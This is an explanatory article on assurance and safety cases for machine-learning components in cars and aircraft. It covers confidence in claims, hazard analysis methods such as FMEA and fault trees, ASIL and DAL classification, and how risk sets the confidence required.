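# Confidence levels in assurance cases for machine-learning applications, and how they are set from the risk of a failure

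## Assurance cases and the meanings of "confidence"

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some stated property. Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose regulations and standards require one. Engineers usually start from a broad claim, like "this braking system is acceptably safe to use", and split it into narrower claims until each rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test report, an inspection or a simulation. They often draw the case as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which links claims to their evidence.

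Much of the vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. Its first part, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. These grounds are the material that would justify someone else's confidence, so a manager who feels sure of a product may still have no assurance.

The same standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that names a property and sets limits on its value. A claim can also limit the uncertainty about the value, the period for which the claim applies and the conditions under which it holds. "The detector is reliable" does not qualify because it sets no limits. "For the next year, on dry taxiways in daylight, the detector will miss a sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations" comes much closer. The conditions in that sentence make up the operating domain,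 the range of circumstances in which the system is meant to work.

The definition of an assurance case changed in December 2025. The earlier edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), which most of the literature still quotes, described a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports the contention that a top-level claim is satisfied. The new edition requires a convincing and *sound* argument, and a note explains that a sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion must be true. On a strict reading, nobody can be certain that they have an assurance case, because any premise might turn out to be false. For example, the test images might not resemble the real airport. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) presents the two researchers' own method for building and judging cases. They accept that fallible people cannot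 know that the premises are true, but think people can aim for belief so well supported that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

That decision is normally whether to put the system into service. Developers build the system and its case together. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors review the case without rebuilding it, sometimes commission their own analyses, and accept or reject the system. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) adds customers and the general public to the possible readers. Graydon describes the assessor's work in more detail in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*. An independent analyst starts at the evidence and moves up the argument, estimating how much confidence each claim deserves. The analyst, or someone who has the analyst's findings, then weighs that confidence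 against the consequences of being wrong.

### Why a learned model strains the method

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its developers have dealt with them. They had flight controls and nuclear plants in mind, and left machine learning to other papers. Such understanding is hard to get for a learned component, meaning a trained model together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

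With ordinary software, engineers write down what the program should do and then check the program against that specification. Developers of learned models, according to Paterson and colleagues, typically replace the detailed specification with representative data sets. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify, and gives the example of a pedestrian in a camera image. The image is a grid of pixel values, and "pedestrian" is not a property of any of them. Nobody can write out a rule for recognizing one, so developers train a model instead. Reviewers then have to judge the model's correctness against a data set, and the quality of that data set must also be argued.

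Inspecting a neural network does not help much either, because a reviewer cannot trace its learned weights to requirements as they could the lines of a conventional program. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety arguments built on component-level understanding cannot fully apply to large neural networks. They add that developers discover a general-purpose model's capabilities after training rather than defining them beforehand.

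Then there is the dependence of errors on data. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a model which has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. Each possible input is therefore permanently right or permanently wrong, and the probability of failure comes from how often the wrong ones turn up:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

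Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the model $f$ responds incorrectly to input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of meeting that input in service. If the detector is moved to an airport with more fog, $\Pr(x)$ changes, and so does the failure rate, even though the model is the same. The formula also applies to conventional programs, but their developers try to find and remove the errors, while the developers of a learned model expect some to remain and cannot list the inputs that trigger them.

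As of 2023, according to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, industry had not agreed on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical setting. So an assessor could fairly question the evidence as well as the argument built on it.

### Four things called a confidence level

Pai works with an aircraft braking and warning system. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a neural network looks for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft gets close to one. Somebody could describe each of these sentences as giving the detector's "confidence level":

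- The detector fails to confirm a No Entry sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
- The assessor is 95% sure that the detector meets the limit of 2 in 10,000.
- The aviation standard requires development to assurance level D for this detector.
- The network gives the label "No Entry sign" a score of 0.97 on this one image.

The limit in the first sentence comes from Pai, and the details in the other three are invented for illustration. The first sentence gives a failure rate as part of a claim, the second gives a confidence that the claim is true, the third gives an assurance level, and the fourth gives a score for one prediction.

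People most easily confuse the failure rate with the confidence that the claim is true, since both are probabilities. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) distinguished them in *Confidence*. The failure rate describes the detector, while the confidence describes what the assessor knows, so another month of testing can change the confidence even though the detector stays the same.

Their modelling also shows why a decision-maker needs both numbers. Suppose an assessor thinks that the most likely probability of failure, each time the system is called on, is 0.003. That is within the band from 0.001 to 0.01, which the industrial standard IEC 61508 labels safety integrity level 2. The assessor's belief is spread over a range of values, and the spread is lopsided because the true probability cannot be below zero but could be much higher than 0.003. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled this belief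 as a log-normal distribution. With a narrow spread, the average of the distribution is 0.004. If the spread widens until the assessor is only about 67% sure that the true value is below 0.01, the average rises to 0.01, the edge of the next, less demanding band, even though the most likely value is still 0.003.

They found a similar result when they asked twelve experts to judge a safety function from a published nuclear case study. Three were outright doubters. The others were about 90% confident that the system belonged in level 2 or better, yet the average failure probability implied by their answers was 0.01, which is on the boundary of level 2.

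Confidence in a claim can be statistical or subjective. Statistical confidence comes from a sampling procedure. Given enough independent test images, a formula bounds the chance that the measured error rate lies far from the true one. Subjective confidence is a degree of belief, and it has to account for everything the formula assumes. Hafver and colleagues give the example of a tool that finds cracks in photographs of a structure. They suppose there is strong evidence that the tool matches human experts on the same test photographs. But the claim of interest compares the tool with an expert who inspects the structure close up, and experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. Testing the tool on ten times as many photographs would not show whether they do. Hafver and colleagues mark the top claim "uncertain".

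Even the statistical meaning of "confidence" varies. Pai notes that some of the machine-learning literature uses the word for the bound on the probability that an estimate is off by more than a set tolerance. In that usage a "confidence" of 0.001 is a good result, which would confuse a certification engineer. Pai uses "probabilistic upper bound" instead. It is clearer to write the failure probability into the claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby advise according to Hafver and colleagues. "The failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 per year" is then either true or false, and "confidence" can mean how sure someone is that it is true.

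An assurance level, by contrast, is a grade that sets how rigorous the development and its evidence must be. Industrial standards call it a SIL, car standards an ASIL and aviation standards a DAL. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely instead on a process whose rigour is proportionate to the severity of a failure's effects. "Level D" therefore does not convert into a percentage. The level also depends on what the detector is used for. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes variants of one sign-reading system that need different levels. Level D, the lowest considered, can be enough for the variant that only shows pilots what it has detected, while the autonomous variant could need B or even A.

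The standards add to the muddle. ISO/IEC/IEEE define an integrity level as a "degree of confidence" that the system meets its associated claim, but note that this level differs from, though is "closely related" to, the likelihood that the claim is met. Bloomfield and colleagues found practitioners using safety integrity levels (SILs) both for the failure probability they judged a system to have and for how sure they were of that judgement.

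The score on a single prediction is furthest from what an assessor needs. It concerns one image and comes from the model whose trustworthiness is in question. Classifiers typically scale their scores to lie between 0 and 1, which makes them look like probabilities. A network can give a wrong answer a score of 0.97. Developers can measure how often answers scored around 0.97 are correct and include that measurement in the case as evidence, but the raw score is not a substitute for it.

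### Required and achieved confidence

Required confidence is how sure a decision-maker must be that a claim is true before relying on it. Achieved confidence is how sure the argument and evidence entitle that person to be. The stakes determine the required confidence, in line with the principle in ISO/IEC/IEEE that greater dependence on a system calls for stronger grounds. They do not affect the achieved confidence, because a test report is no more convincing when the application is dangerous.

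Assurance levels blur this distinction too. Graydon observes that a level can specify the confidence needed in a claim about the whole system, or in one component once designers have passed the requirement down to it. It can also roughly indicate the confidence that the resulting evidence justifies. "This is a level C component" might therefore mean that the component's role calls for level C, or that its developers did the work that level C prescribes. If a manufacturer later reuses the component in a more critical role, that role may call for a more demanding level, even though the developers' work still meets level C.

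Regulators have tended to be clearer about the failure rate than about the confidence. Much British nuclear regulation rests on the principle that the claimed failure rate should be as low as reasonably practicable. A study of computers in that industry, which shared two contributors with *Confidence*, recommended a companion principle that people should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that the claim is true. Nobody had adopted it when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2007.

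### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

The two numbers correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world, such as whether low sun will wash out the next sign that the aircraft passes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, such as not knowing whether the detector's true miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or 5 in 10,000. More evidence, such as further testing, can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. A target failure rate caps the harm expected from aleatory uncertainty, and a required confidence limits how much epistemic uncertainty a decision-maker will accept.

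Software engineers once objected that programs fail systematically, so "reliability" was meaningless for software. Bloomfield and colleagues recall being told this some thirty years before their paper. The reply, now widely accepted, is that the circumstances that make a program fail will do so every time, but nobody knows beforehand what those circumstances are or when they will arise. The same applies to a trained model with fixed weights.

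Confidence intervals also capture only part of our uncertainty about the world. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* borrows a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. From lowest to highest, the levels concern randomness in the world, statistical confidence intervals, the completeness of the evidence, and knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work. A test set with no snowy images can yield a narrow interval, but it leaves a doubt about the completeness of the evidence that more images of the same sort will not remove. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a further doubt about whether the case has the right top-level claim.

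### From a predicted failure to a decision

To build a complete assurance case, engineers first predict a failure mode, a particular way the component can fail, such as the detector not confirming a sign that is there. They work out what that failure could do to the aircraft and the people around it, and give it a risk level. They derive a target failure rate and a required confidence from the risk level. They write the target rate into a claim, along with the operating domain in which the claim must hold, and gather evidence for it through testing, analysis and review. Developers and assessors judge how much confidence the argument and evidence achieve. Whoever has authority to approve the system then compares the achieved confidence with the required confidence, and accepts or rejects the system.

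## From a predicted failure to a risk level

Engineers can look for failures by taking one part, such as a camera or a trained model, asking how it might fail, and tracing the effects up to the whole car or aircraft. They can also start with what the whole machine has to do and ask what would happen if it stopped doing it or did it wrongly. Both methods should produce a list of hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to harm. Engineers then give each hazard, and the failures that could cause it, a risk level based on how bad the effect would be and, in some schemes, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avert the harm.

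### Working up from the parts

The usual bottom-up method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied it to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. Analysts use a worksheet to list each function, the ways it could fail, each failure's effect and severity, and the possible causes. They then estimate how likely each cause is, note which design features would prevent or detect it, and estimate the chance of detection.

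Becker and colleagues stopped after identifying the causes, because they had no specific design and so no data for the remaining steps. They still found 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults. In one row of the worksheet, the control module miscalculates the steering correction, which may make the car drift out of its lane. They list causes ranging from a loose connector to a fault in the algorithm.

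### Working down from the functions

Aviation's top-down counterpart is the functional hazard assessment. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises manufacturers to prepare one early and update it as the design develops. Engineers consider both loss and malfunction of the functions of the aircraft and its systems, so a warning that never sounds and one that sounds for no reason are separate entries. Aviation engineers call the results "failure conditions", which Pai treats as another name for hazards.

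Becker and colleagues did something similar for the car with a hazard and operability study. They listed 24 functions and applied seven guidewords to each: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. For the function "calculate the steering needed to return to the path", "less than intended" means a correction that is too weak, and "incorrect direction" means one toward the wrong side. They identified 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard for the whole car. They combined these results with those of another method and arrived at five hazards, including steering too little, steering too much and losing the system unexpectedly.

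### Joining the two with a fault tree

A fault tree connects a hazard at the top to failures of parts at the bottom. The analyst writes down the hazard, asks what could directly cause it, and joins the causes with a gate. An AND gate means all the causes must occur together, while an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until no event needs to be broken down further.

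Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built such a tree for a self-parking car that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. The top event is a collision with injury. They trace it to events such as the presence of a pedestrian, the detection of that pedestrian and the braking, and then attach operating conditions to each event. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. Braking depends on speed and on whether the road is wet, snowy or covered in gravel. A branch of the tree can therefore end in a condition such as fog, even when every part of the car is working. The paper gives these conditions measurable limits, such as visibility in metres, and uses them to define the operating domain.

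Dangerous failure modes from the FMEA should reappear low in the fault tree. If one appears in only one of the two analyses, the analysts have missed something. The FAA warns that a bottom-up FMEA typically identifies only a component's dominant failure modes. It gives the example of a more obscure failure, an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which the monitor can fail to detect. A fault tree helps analysts find where such a fault could defeat an otherwise safe design. Engineers can also add probabilities to the tree and use it to divide a target failure rate among the parts.

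### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, derives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from three ratings. Becker and colleagues reproduce the classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
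| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a highway. It does not measure how often the failure happens. Controllability accounts for anyone who could prevent the harm by reacting in time, including passengers and people near the car.

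The standard then gives an ASIL for each of the 36 combinations of classes from 1 upward. They follow a simple pattern, so it is enough to add up the three class numbers:

| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

ASIL D is the most demanding level. QM stands for quality management, and means that the developer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

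In an example from Becker and colleagues, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when the lane-centering system steers too little. The car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. Someone could die, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this situation, so exposure is E4. The driver has stopped paying attention and cannot take over at once, so controllability is C3. The sum is 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D.

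With an attentive driver, the same hazard is only ASIL B, because controllability in the table moves from C3 to C1. The level therefore depends on an assumption about the driver's attention. The system steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road, but several reports described drivers misusing such systems. One study that Becker and colleagues cite found that a distracted driver needs about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning. Others suggest that the driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. Becker and colleagues decided to classify the attentive and inattentive cases separately.

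They found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for highly automated cars, which may not have a steering wheel, and used C3 throughout.

A full assessment repeats this for many situations. Becker and colleagues wrote 48, varying the speed, the type of road, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. Each hazard takes the highest ASIL it gets in any situation. Even a potentially fatal hazard can be rated QM if the situation is very rare and drivers can normally control the car (S3, E1, C2).

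### Aircraft: from minor to catastrophic

Aviation classifies a failure condition by its severity alone. The FAA describes each class by its effects on the aircraft, on the people aboard or nearby, and on the flight crew:

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers, cabin crew and others | Flight crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety or operation | Inconvenience | No effect on workload |
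| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or capabilities | Physical discomfort | Slight increase in workload |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or capabilities | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or a significant increase in workload |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins or capabilities | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Distress or workload so great that the crew may not do its tasks accurately or completely |
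| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation |

Engineers consider the weather, the phase of flight and the crew's ability to respond when they decide how severe the effect would be, rather than scoring exposure and controllability separately. They may count on the crew to notice a failure and limit the damage, but must also consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all. Each severity class from minor upward has a maximum frequency for the failure.

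Failures need to be classified in combination as well as individually, because a common cause can produce several at once. The FAA notes that conditions that are minor or major on their own may be hazardous or catastrophic together.

### When an accurate output is dangerous

An FMEA asks how a component might fail. With a learned model, that question can miss some of the danger. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways in which a model's output can lead to a hazard, whether or not the model has failed. They call an output "expected" if it is in line with what developers saw when they validated the model, and "unexpected" if nobody anticipated it or saw it then. An output is "accurate" if it lies within set bounds of the true or optimal value. This gives four hazard contribution modes, each with a hypothetical example:

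| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping model correctly measures the distance to lane markings that no longer apply, and the car enters the neighbouring lane. | Sensor errors that developers did not allow for make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car crosses it. |
| **Unexpected** | A collision-avoidance model on a drone banks left, a manoeuvre that its training rewarded. The aircraft coming head-on follows the rules of the air and banks right, into the drone's path. | A pedestrian detector with good average scores misses a person in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake. |

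Conversely, an inaccurate output can be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers call a lane measurement accurate if it is within 10 cm. On a wide, empty road, an error of 20 cm may not matter. On a narrow bridge, an error of 8 cm could be enough for the car to scrape the barrier, even though the measurement counts as accurate. Because an output can meet one limit but not another, Smith and colleagues separate three: a bound on accuracy, the requirement that the component must meet, and a safety threshold that engineers derive from the whole system.

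In the lane-keeping example, the measurement is correct for the paint on the road but wrong for the lane the car should follow. An analyst who only looks for ways to violate the requirement will miss this hazard, because the model meets the requirement. That remains true even if one fairly objects to the label "accurate" on the grounds that the developers wrote the wrong requirement.

The distinction between expected and unexpected matters mainly because the two need different remedies. Developers can reduce expected problems beforehand, for example by adding old lane markings to the training and test data. For unexpected outputs, Smith and colleagues think engineers will have to rely more on monitoring the model in service and on other parts of the system that can recover from an error. They recommend using their scheme alongside FMEA, as a guide to thinking about hazards rather than a complete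 list of them.

### One model, several risk levels

A risk level applies to an effect on the whole system, so a model has no risk level until somebody decides what to use it for. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification for AI in cars, therefore leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle. The developers of the AI part start from the resulting safety requirements. The specification covers both malfunctions, which are the subject of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies, where the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. When a pedestrian detector misses someone in the dark, the cause is usually a functional insufficiency.

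The same model can also have several risk levels within one car. One example, with invented ratings, is a pedestrian detector in a driverless car in town. If it misses a pedestrian, the car may kill them (S3), pedestrians are common (E4), and nobody in the car can intervene (C3), so the failure is ASIL D. If it reports a pedestrian who is not there, the car brakes for no reason and the car behind may hit it. Injuries are likely to be less severe (S2), there is often a car behind (E4), and its driver can normally brake in time (C2). These ratings add up to 8, so this failure is ASIL B.

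The difference matters because developers can usually trade one error for the other. If they lower the score at which the detector reports a pedestrian, it will miss fewer people and raise more false alarms. An overall accuracy figure counts both errors equally and so cannot show whether the detector is acceptable, which is why the safety case needs a separate claim for each error.

Becker and colleagues rated steering too little as ASIL B and steering too much as ASIL D for their lane-centering system with an attentive driver. A single fault could cause both, for instance if the control module calculated the steering correction only intermittently. A safety goal that covers several hazards takes the strictest ASIL among them.

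Two failures of the same system can also have the same level. In Pai's aircraft sign detector, a lost alert and a malfunctioning alert are both minor, partly because the pilots also watch for signs.

### Failures that nobody predicted

People can classify only the failures they have thought of. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* tested how well the method works in a hospital, where staff had analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The staff left out failures related to omitted doses, although these were the most common failures in the hospital trust's own incident database. Colleagues who looked at the results afterwards thought of other missing failures.

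Guidewords make omissions less likely because analysts must consider every function in several ways. But Becker and colleagues caution that their 153 malfunctions are not exhaustive, and that the list depends on how the analyst defines the functions and interprets the guidewords. A complete list is even harder to produce for learned models. "Fails to detect a pedestrian" is an obvious entry for the worksheet, but it has countless variations, such as failing to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark wall.

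### Experts who disagree

The FAA calls the classification of failure conditions "necessarily qualitative". Engineers can use tests or simulations to check a complicated effect, but somebody still has to judge whether a loss of safety margin is "significant" or "large".

Such judgements can vary widely. Radiotherapy departments also use FMEA, with scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British centre scored 34 failure modes individually. For 17 of them, the scores on at least one scale differed by more than 5 points. The staff then met and agreed on final scores. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures independently and the team discussed any differences until it reached agreement. The team did not formally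 record how large the differences were, so a reader of the final scores cannot tell whether the physicists first gave 4 and 5 or 2 and 9.

The car industry has the same problem. Its scales have fewer classes, which leaves less room for disagreement, but moving one rating by a single class is often enough to change the ASIL. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of hazard analysis* proposes explicit rules for choosing the severity, exposure and controllability classes. The severity and controllability rules were tried out in a workshop with international safety experts and then adjusted. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and example results that engineers can compare with their own, but only for collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion. Rules like these make two teams more likely to reach the same answer,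 but both could still be wrong. In the hospital study, the teams' scores showed no significant correlation with the incident database, and their ratings for severity and probability were much higher. The teams were not necessarily wrong, because incident databases also have gaps.

### Multiplying the scores

FMEA teams often need to decide which failures to deal with first. Many of them multiply the three scores into a risk priority number:

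$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Here $S$ is severity, $O$ is how often the failure occurs, and $D$ is how hard it is to detect, each rated from 1 to 10. The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and teams assume a higher number means a higher risk.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed". The main problem is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. The scale also has large gaps. For example, the highest possible value is 1,000 and the next is 900. The effect of a small change in one score also depends on the other two. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 100 points if the others are both 10, but only 1 point if they are both 1.

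For safety, the worst flaw is that very different failures can get the same number. Quality Digest, a trade publication, gives the example of one failure scored 10, 1 and 9 and another scored 1, 10 and 9. Both sets of scores multiply to 90, although the first failure is extremely severe and very rare while the second is trivial and happens all the time. The radiotherapy team with the two physicists studied failures further if they scored 100 or more, partly to keep the list manageable. That rule alone would exclude both failures from further study, even though the first could kill a patient.

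Multiplication can also magnify disagreement between experts. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest number given by any one person in a group was 320, while the highest group average was 207.

ISO 26262 replaces the multiplication with a table of combinations. But the table follows a sum, so each class of exposure can offset one class of severity. A possibly fatal hazard in a low-probability situation (S3, E2, C3) is ASIL B, and so is a hazard that causes at most moderate injuries in a common one (S1, E4, C3). Aviation's severity classes do not depend on exposure. A failure that would destroy the aircraft is catastrophic however rare the circumstances, and engineers account for that rarity only when they estimate the probability of the failure condition.

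## From a risk level to the confidence required

A more serious failure calls for a lower failure rate. Drivers can put up with a faulty seat heater far more often than with faulty brakes. Engineers should also be surer of what they claim about the brakes, because anyone who relies on a claim faces both the failures it allows for and the chance that it is false.

### Doubt adds to the risk

Bloomfield and colleagues put the two risks into one formula. Suppose an expert claims that a system's probability of failure, each time something calls on it, is at most $p$. The expert has doubt $x$ about the claim, and so confidence $1-x$, but cannot say anything more detailed. To be safe, assume the worst either way. If the claim is true, the failure probability is as high as the claim allows, which is $p$. If the claim is false, the system fails every time. Weighting the two cases by how likely the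 expert thinks they are gives

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le (1-x)\,p + x \cdot 1 = x + p - xp$$

The product $xp$ is normally tiny, so the bound is roughly the doubt plus the claimed failure probability. A doubt of 1% therefore adds about 1 in 100 to the bound, however low the claimed failure probability is.

If the most that people will tolerate is a failure probability of $L$, the doubt can be at most

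$$x = \frac{L-p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, and the engineers claim 1 in 10,000 to leave a margin. Then $x$ is 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.0009, so they need at least 99.91% confidence. If the limit and the claim are both 100 times stricter, they need at least 99.9991%.

| Tolerated failure probability | Claimed upper limit | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
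| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Never fails | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 99.9995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9991% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Never fails | 99.999% |

Making a stronger claim hardly increases the permissible doubt. Even if engineers claim that the system never fails, their doubt cannot exceed the limit, so a more serious failure, which lowers the limit, also lowers the permissible doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues think that real experts are unlikely ever to express more than 99.999% confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

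### When a false claim does not mean certain failure

The formula rests on a very pessimistic premise. A sign detector that missed every sign would not survive its first day of testing. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that the expert is sure of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100, although they consider it harder to defend. If the claim of 1 in 10,000 is false, the failure probability is then at most 1 in 100, and the condition becomes

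$$(1-x)\times 0.0001 + x \times 0.01 \le 0.001$$

This gives a maximum doubt of about 0.09. The engineers need 91% confidence instead of 99.91%, purely because they have ruled out the worst cases.

Under the milder assumption, a graver failure does not always require a higher confidence level. With the stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 and a claim of 1 in 1,000,000, the required confidence is again 91%, provided the engineers are sure that the failure probability is no worse than 1 in 10,000. That takes much more evidence than ruling out anything worse than 1 in 100. If 1 in 100 is all they can rule out, the required confidence under the stricter limit goes back to 99.91%. A graver failure therefore still requires more evidence, but engineers can supply part of it by showing how high the failure probability could be at worst.

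Testing is one way to do that. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out how the bound changes when a system handles a number of demands without failing. A single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that is bad enough to matter but good enough to have passed by luck. Their expert starts with a claim of at most 1 failure in 2,000 demands:

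| Demands without failure | Bound if 90% confident at the start | Bound if 99% confident at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

To meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, an expert who starts with 99% confidence needs no more than ten successes, and one who starts with 90% needs no more than 100. A more serious failure still requires more testing. By the same formula, an expert who is 99% confident in a claim of 1 in 200,000 needs about 740 successes to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000, compared with 7 for a claim of 1 in 2,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the test demands are representative of real use and that the testers recognize every failure.

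No amount of testing brings the bound below the original claim of 1 in 2,000, but an expert can get below it by allowing some chance that the system has no faults. Suppose the expert who is 99% confident of the claim also thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is faultless. After 50 successes, the bound is then 0.00012 instead of 0.00057. Bishop and colleagues find such a belief plausible for a simple program that has been formally verified. It seems hard to justify for an image classifier, because its developers expect errors to remain.

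### Grades and target rates in the standards

Engineers generally look up the risk level in a standard instead of calculating a required confidence this way. The standard gives them a grade and usually a target failure rate.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 has two scales. One is for systems that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other is for those in frequent or continuous use:

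| Grade | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

For cars, engineers derive the ASIL from severity, exposure and controllability. ISO 26262 then limits how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal. The limit is $10^{-8}$ per hour for ASIL D and $10^{-7}$ for ASIL C. For ASIL B, $10^{-7}$ is only recommended, and ASIL A has no limit. None of these figures applies to software.

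In aviation, the severity class sets the target rate and also the development assurance level, before any adjustment for how the system's parts back each other up. DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level:

| Severity | Level | Maximum average probability per flight hour | Software objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
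| Catastrophic | A | $10^{-9}$ | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | $10^{-7}$ | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | $10^{-5}$ | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | $10^{-3}$ | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | E | None | 0 | 0 |

The limit for catastrophic failures comes from dividing a target for the whole aircraft. If system failures are allowed to cause one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours, and there are about 100 ways for that to happen, each way is allowed to cause one in a billion hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the limit by flying a test aircraft. Bishop and colleagues mention railway signalling applications with a limit a thousand times lower.

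The standards give much less guidance on how confident anyone must be that a system meets its target. Bloomfield and colleagues searched the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 for the word "confidence" and found that the hardware part required at least 70% confidence in failure data, while the software part did not mention confidence. In their SIL 2 example, the average failure probability reached the edge of SIL 1 at 67% confidence, only slightly below that 70%.

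### What a higher grade adds

A higher grade mostly means more work and more checking. The biggest step in DO-178C is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives, many of them about the detailed design and the source code. Going from B to A adds only two, but 12 more objectives need independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must verify it.

The testing requirements also get stricter. At level C, testers must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes if it detects a sign and the aircraft is moving faster than walking pace. Testers would need one pair of cases that differ only in whether the program detects a sign, and another pair that differ only in the aircraft's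 speed.

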